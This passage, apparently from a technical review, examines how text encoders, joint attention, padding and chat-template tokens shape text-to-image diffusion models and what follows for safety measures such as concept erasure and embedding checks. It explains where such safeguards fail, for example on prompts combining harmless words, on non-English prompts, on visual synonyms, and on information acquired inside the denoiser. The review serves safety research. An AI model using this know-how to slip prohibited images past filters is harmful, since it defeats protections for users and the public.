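| FLUX.2 | Mistral-3 (Qwen3 in the small Klein version) | Transformer | Joint attention |
| Krea 2 | Qwen3-VL | Transformer | Joint attention |

A newer encoder can do better on one benchmark and worse on another. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained the same denoiser with three kinds of text encoder (CLIP, T5 and a language model), using 1.5 billion image-text pairs. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours and positions, the language model scored 72.6, CLIP 70.4 and T5 65.3. On a second benchmark, which tests combinations of objects and attributes, CLIP scored 51.4, the language model 48.6 and T5 48.0. This CLIP encoder had no causal mask and consistently did better than a version with one.

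Combining encoders may also help less than it seems. Each encoder needs an adapter, a small network that fits its vectors to the denoiser. *i1* (2026) suggests that much of the gain from a second encoder comes from the extra adapter rather than from different information about the text. In the same study, T5-style encoders and language models were both competitive. All of these scores come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show which encoder is hardest to attack.

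### Text that changes inside the denoiser

In a U-Net with cross-attention, the picture draws on the text but the text never changes. Every layer receives the same text embedding. Joint attention instead puts the text and image positions into one sequence and lets each position draw on all the others:

softmax( [Q_text ; Q_image] [K_text ; K_image]ᵀ / √d ) [V_text ; V_image]

The semicolons mean that the image rows follow the text rows. An image position can still draw on the word "dog", but the vector for "dog" can now also draw on the partly denoised image and the other words. Each transformer block passes the altered text vectors to the next block. At the next denoising step, the text vectors start again from the encoder's output.

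Some models keep separate weights for text and image positions, and others share one set. *SeFi-Image* uses separate weights in its early blocks and shared weights in later ones. Chen and colleagues' model shares most weights throughout and has about 66 per cent fewer parameters than a design with separate weights, with little loss of quality.

In models with joint attention, the text vectors that influence the picture start as the text embedding but change during denoising. A safeguard that checks the embedding before denoising therefore cannot check what those vectors will later contain.

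### How much context the denoiser works out for itself

A transformer denoiser also seems to rely less on the encoder. Spingarn and colleagues tested this by removing information about the rest of the prompt from each word's vector. For "red" in "a red cube", they averaged the vectors for "red" from at least ten unrelated sentences with the word in the same position. The average still represents "red" and its position, but contains nothing about the cube. When the tokeniser split a word, they averaged only over sentences containing the whole word.

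A vision-language model then compared the resulting pictures with those from the normal embedding. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, it judged the pictures without context as good or better in at least 65 per cent of cases on most benchmarks. It judged the normal pictures as good or better in roughly 70 to 90 per cent, so removing the context did slight harm. The models could even distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. In a smaller test, people saw no clear difference in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

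Context mattered more for lettering, partly because quotation marks change the vector of the word inside them. The share fell to between 24 and 37 per cent for lettering, and was between 41.5 and 57 per cent for long, detailed prompts.

The same treatment ruined the older models, where the share was 4 per cent for SDXL and 0.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net, but CLIP's end token could also explain it. Their method fills the positions after the words with vectors from an empty prompt, which would remove the end token's summary. Stable Diffusion 2 can draw a fitting picture from that summary alone.

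They therefore also compared a transformer and a U-Net that used the same frozen T5 encoder, on a set of artificial prompts. The transformer's share was 67.56 per cent and the U-Net's was 26.27 per cent. This is evidence that the denoisers themselves differ, although CLIP probably also contributed to the extreme figures for the older models.

In version 1.4, the colour of a "black sheep" depended on vectors other than the one for "black". A transformer denoiser can apparently combine "black" and "sheep" itself. This also makes it harder to decide where to apply a safeguard. If words are harmless separately but describe something prohibited together, the denoiser may combine them even when no single text vector represents the combination. A detector may still find the combination in the normal embedding, which usually contains context.

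### The decisive layer disappears

Causal tracing found one decisive location in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.1, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token. In a 2024 follow-up, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on SDXL and DeepFloyd and found no such location in either. They conclude that such a location arises only when a model uses a CLIP encoder by itself.

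The reasons may differ between the two models. SDXL has two encoders, so when tracing restores a layer in one, the other may still send corrupted vectors to the denoiser. T5 in DeepFloyd has no causal mask, so the subject's last token is no better placed than its other tokens to collect information about the whole subject. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Although restoring the first layer is not enough in SDXL, that layer may still matter, because many more concepts went missing when Hong and colleagues blocked an attribute word there.

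The denoisers differ too. In SDXL, only about 5 per cent of the U-Net's layers could restore the content, and no location in DeepFloyd's U-Net restored it strongly. Giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt still worked in both models. In DeepFloyd, however, the right layers depended on the prompt, so anyone editing the model would have to search for them again for each fact. The identity of the British monarch could be changed using layers starting at 6, while the US president required layers starting at 12.

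### Padding that is ignored, learned or filled in later

*Padding Tone* compares six models and finds that padding can carry meaning when it leaves the text encoder, or can pick up information inside the denoiser.

The researchers ran the same replacement test on the encoder's output as on the end token, keeping either the words or the padding. They used the kernel inception distance (KID) to measure how far the resulting pictures were from normal ones. KID applies the maximum mean discrepancy to Inception's features, and lower values mean more similar sets of pictures.

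| Model | Was the text encoder trained for drawing? | KID, words only | KID, padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | No | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | No | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1 | No | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Yes | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Yes | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In LLaMA-UNet, which joins a language model to a U-Net, images generated from the padding alone were much closer to the normal images than those generated from the words alone. Most of the meaning was in the padding nearest the words. Images generated from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

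Training explains whether padding positions carry meaning better than the choice of encoder does. Training on pictures added a small set of weights to LLaMA-UNet's encoder, and when the researchers reduced the strength of those weights, fewer padding positions carried meaning.

Joint attention lets the padding pick up information inside the denoiser, after the text encoder has finished. To test this in FLUX.1, the researchers replaced either the padding vectors or the word vectors before every attention block at every step, so that the replaced tokens could not pass on anything they had picked up. With only the words left intact, the pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.91 to the normal ones. With only the padding intact, the similarity was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for an all-padding prompt. The padding had therefore acquired information inside the denoiser, though more about appearance than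 subject. For a prompt about a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a cosy picture that did not match the scene well.

Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL can't use padding in this way, because cross-attention never changes the text vectors. In FLUX.1, an embedding check can ignore the padding if it runs before denoising, but a monitor inside the denoiser would have to include it.

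### Template tokens that collect the object's identity

Language-model encoders were built for conversation, so the program also surrounds the prompt with a chat template, whose tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In Qwen-Image, five of these tokens still follow the prompt when the text reaches the denoiser.

Li and colleagues found that these five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from image positions to text on GenEval's short prompts. In FLUX.2, which keeps 33 template tokens, the figure was 92 per cent. On long prompts in Qwen-Image, the words received more attention in total, but each template token still received about seven times as much as each word.

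The template tokens contribute little when they enter the denoiser. Li and colleagues averaged these tokens' vectors over 100 prompts and used the average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the normal pictures was 0.99, though a few pictures lost their object when guidance was off. For a picture of an apple, they also stopped the template tokens from taking information from either the words or the image positions inside the denoiser. Cutting off the words made little difference, but cutting off the image positions made the apple disappear within two blocks. Information about the apple seems to pass from the word to the picture in the first block, and from the picture to the template tokens in the second.

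Li and colleagues call the template tokens registers that hold the object's identity. Their evidence is mostly examples from a version of Qwen-Image shortened to two denoising steps, of which they ran only one. When they replaced the template tokens' internal values in an apple picture with those from a banana picture, the apple disappeared but no banana appeared. The image positions must therefore also hold part of the identity.

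A larger test switched off 288 of the denoiser's 1,440 attention heads. Switching off the heads that attended most to the words lowered the GenEval score only from 76.1 to 75.5, while switching off those that attended most to the template tokens lowered it to 69.6. Switching off random heads lowered it to 51.3. However, the heads were switched off only in the last 80 per cent of the steps, so the test can't show how the object first appears in the image.

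So high attention to a token is no better a sign that the token carries meaning here than it was for the start token in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A detector that checked the template tokens for unwanted concepts before denoising might find little, even though those tokens later help to maintain the object.

### Finding a concept in a transformer

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* takes account of this problem by measuring what a token adds to the picture as well as how much attention it receives. For text token j and image position i, the attention contribution is

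cᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ vⱼʰ W_Oʰ ‖

where aᵢⱼʰ is the attention weight in head h, vⱼʰ is the token's value vector and W_Oʰ converts that head's result into the layer's common format. The double bars give the length of the sum. A token with a large weight and an almost empty value therefore scores low.

The researchers averaged the contributions over image positions, prompts and seeds, then chose the blocks that contributed most. To check the choice, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as one with "a character" in place of "Batman". FLUX.1 has no fixed text input to swap at each block, so they ran it with both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks.

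They applied this to 1,279 targets, including 1,108 artists. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA, which uses a small language model as its encoder, and was more spread out in PixArt-Alpha. In FLUX.1, replacing the text given to a few blocks suppressed characters, places and celebrities more easily than animals. A concept's location therefore varies with the model, as does the timing of the prompt's effect, which differed between Stable Diffusion and PixArt-Alpha.

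In PixArt-Alpha, 4 of the 28 blocks were enough to make about 80 per cent of the artists' styles unrecognisable, while Van Gogh's style required about 12. These counts depend on a threshold. In a separate comparison with six blocks, the average style score fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. Trying every run of six neighbouring blocks lowered it slightly further, to 0.77, but took 28 times as long.

The same study retrained 5 of PixArt-Alpha's 28 blocks to erase each of 30 artists' styles. This worked about as well as retraining all 28 and did less harm to other styles. But the scores came from pictures made with prompts, so they don't show whether retraining removed a style from the model or only stopped prompts from producing it.

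### Moving safeguards to FLUX.1

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) says erasure methods from Stable Diffusion are hard to reuse on FLUX.1 because of several features, including its transformer, T5 encoder and flow matching. Flow matching trains the denoiser to predict the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise.

Joint attention causes a particular problem for UCE, which calculates new key and value matrices for a fixed text vector. In FLUX.1 that vector is fixed only when it enters the first block. After that it depends on the picture and the other words, so matrices calculated from the encoder's output no longer match what later blocks receive. Where text and image share weights, changing these matrices also changes how the denoiser processes the picture.

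Methods that don't edit weights also need adapting. To adapt SafeGuider's end-token check to T5, Qi and colleagues used the token that closes a T5 prompt. T5 wasn't trained to make this token summarise a caption, but the token can contain information from the whole prompt. The adapted check caught about as many unsafe prompts as the original. However, the steering method from the July AEGIS study protected FLUX.1 much less well than Stable Diffusion, even with newly selected attention heads.

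There is less evidence on erasure in newer models because researchers often use older ones, which makes their results comparable. In February 2026, Fengpeng Li and colleagues still ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, citing many earlier studies that had done the same.

### What belongs to CLIP and what does not

The end token's role as a summary comes from CLIP's contrastive training. FLUX.1 still receives that summary as a separate input, but *i1* found that a text-to-image model may not need one. The 77-position limit also comes from CLIP. FLUX.1 allows 512 positions, so it can receive much longer prompts, but text beyond that limit is still cut off.

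Some newer models also have CLIP's causal mask. T5 has no such mask, but ordinary language models do, and models such as Qwen-Image use one as their text encoder. In "a pool by a table", a language model's vector for "pool" contains nothing about the table, because "table" comes later. Joint attention may make up for this by letting the two words exchange information inside the denoiser, so these models may not share Stable Diffusion 1.4's bias towards the first-named animal.

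Other failures do not depend on a particular encoder. A filter can still interpret a prompt differently from the image model, and a more capable encoder may increase the mismatch. *Lens* reports that strong language encoders let a model trained on English captions follow prompts in other languages. An English-only filter would then miss prompts that the model can follow.

Visual synonyms don't depend on CLIP either, since a better encoder can't stop white flour from looking like snow.

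### What outsiders cannot test

These comparisons require access to a model's weights. According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 AI image models*, the Dev version of FLUX.2 has downloadable weights, but Pro and Flex are available only as online services. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* model card says the company evaluated and reduced risks before release. Outsiders can examine the Dev version stage by stage, but they can't assume the online versions have the same safeguards or weaknesses.

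Researchers can still type prompts into a closed service and count how often it returns a prohibited picture. This measures how well the whole system blocks such pictures, which is what most users and regulators need to know, but it can't show which stage blocked them. A refusal may come from a filter on the words, a check of the embedding or a classifier that rejected the finished picture. If the service returns a harmless picture, another program may have rewritten the prompt before the encoder received it. *Lens* includes such a program, which turns vague requests into detailed prompts.

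Outsiders also cannot swap a text vector or restore a layer. The same limit kept Daras and Dimakis from testing their explanation of DALL-E 2's invented words.
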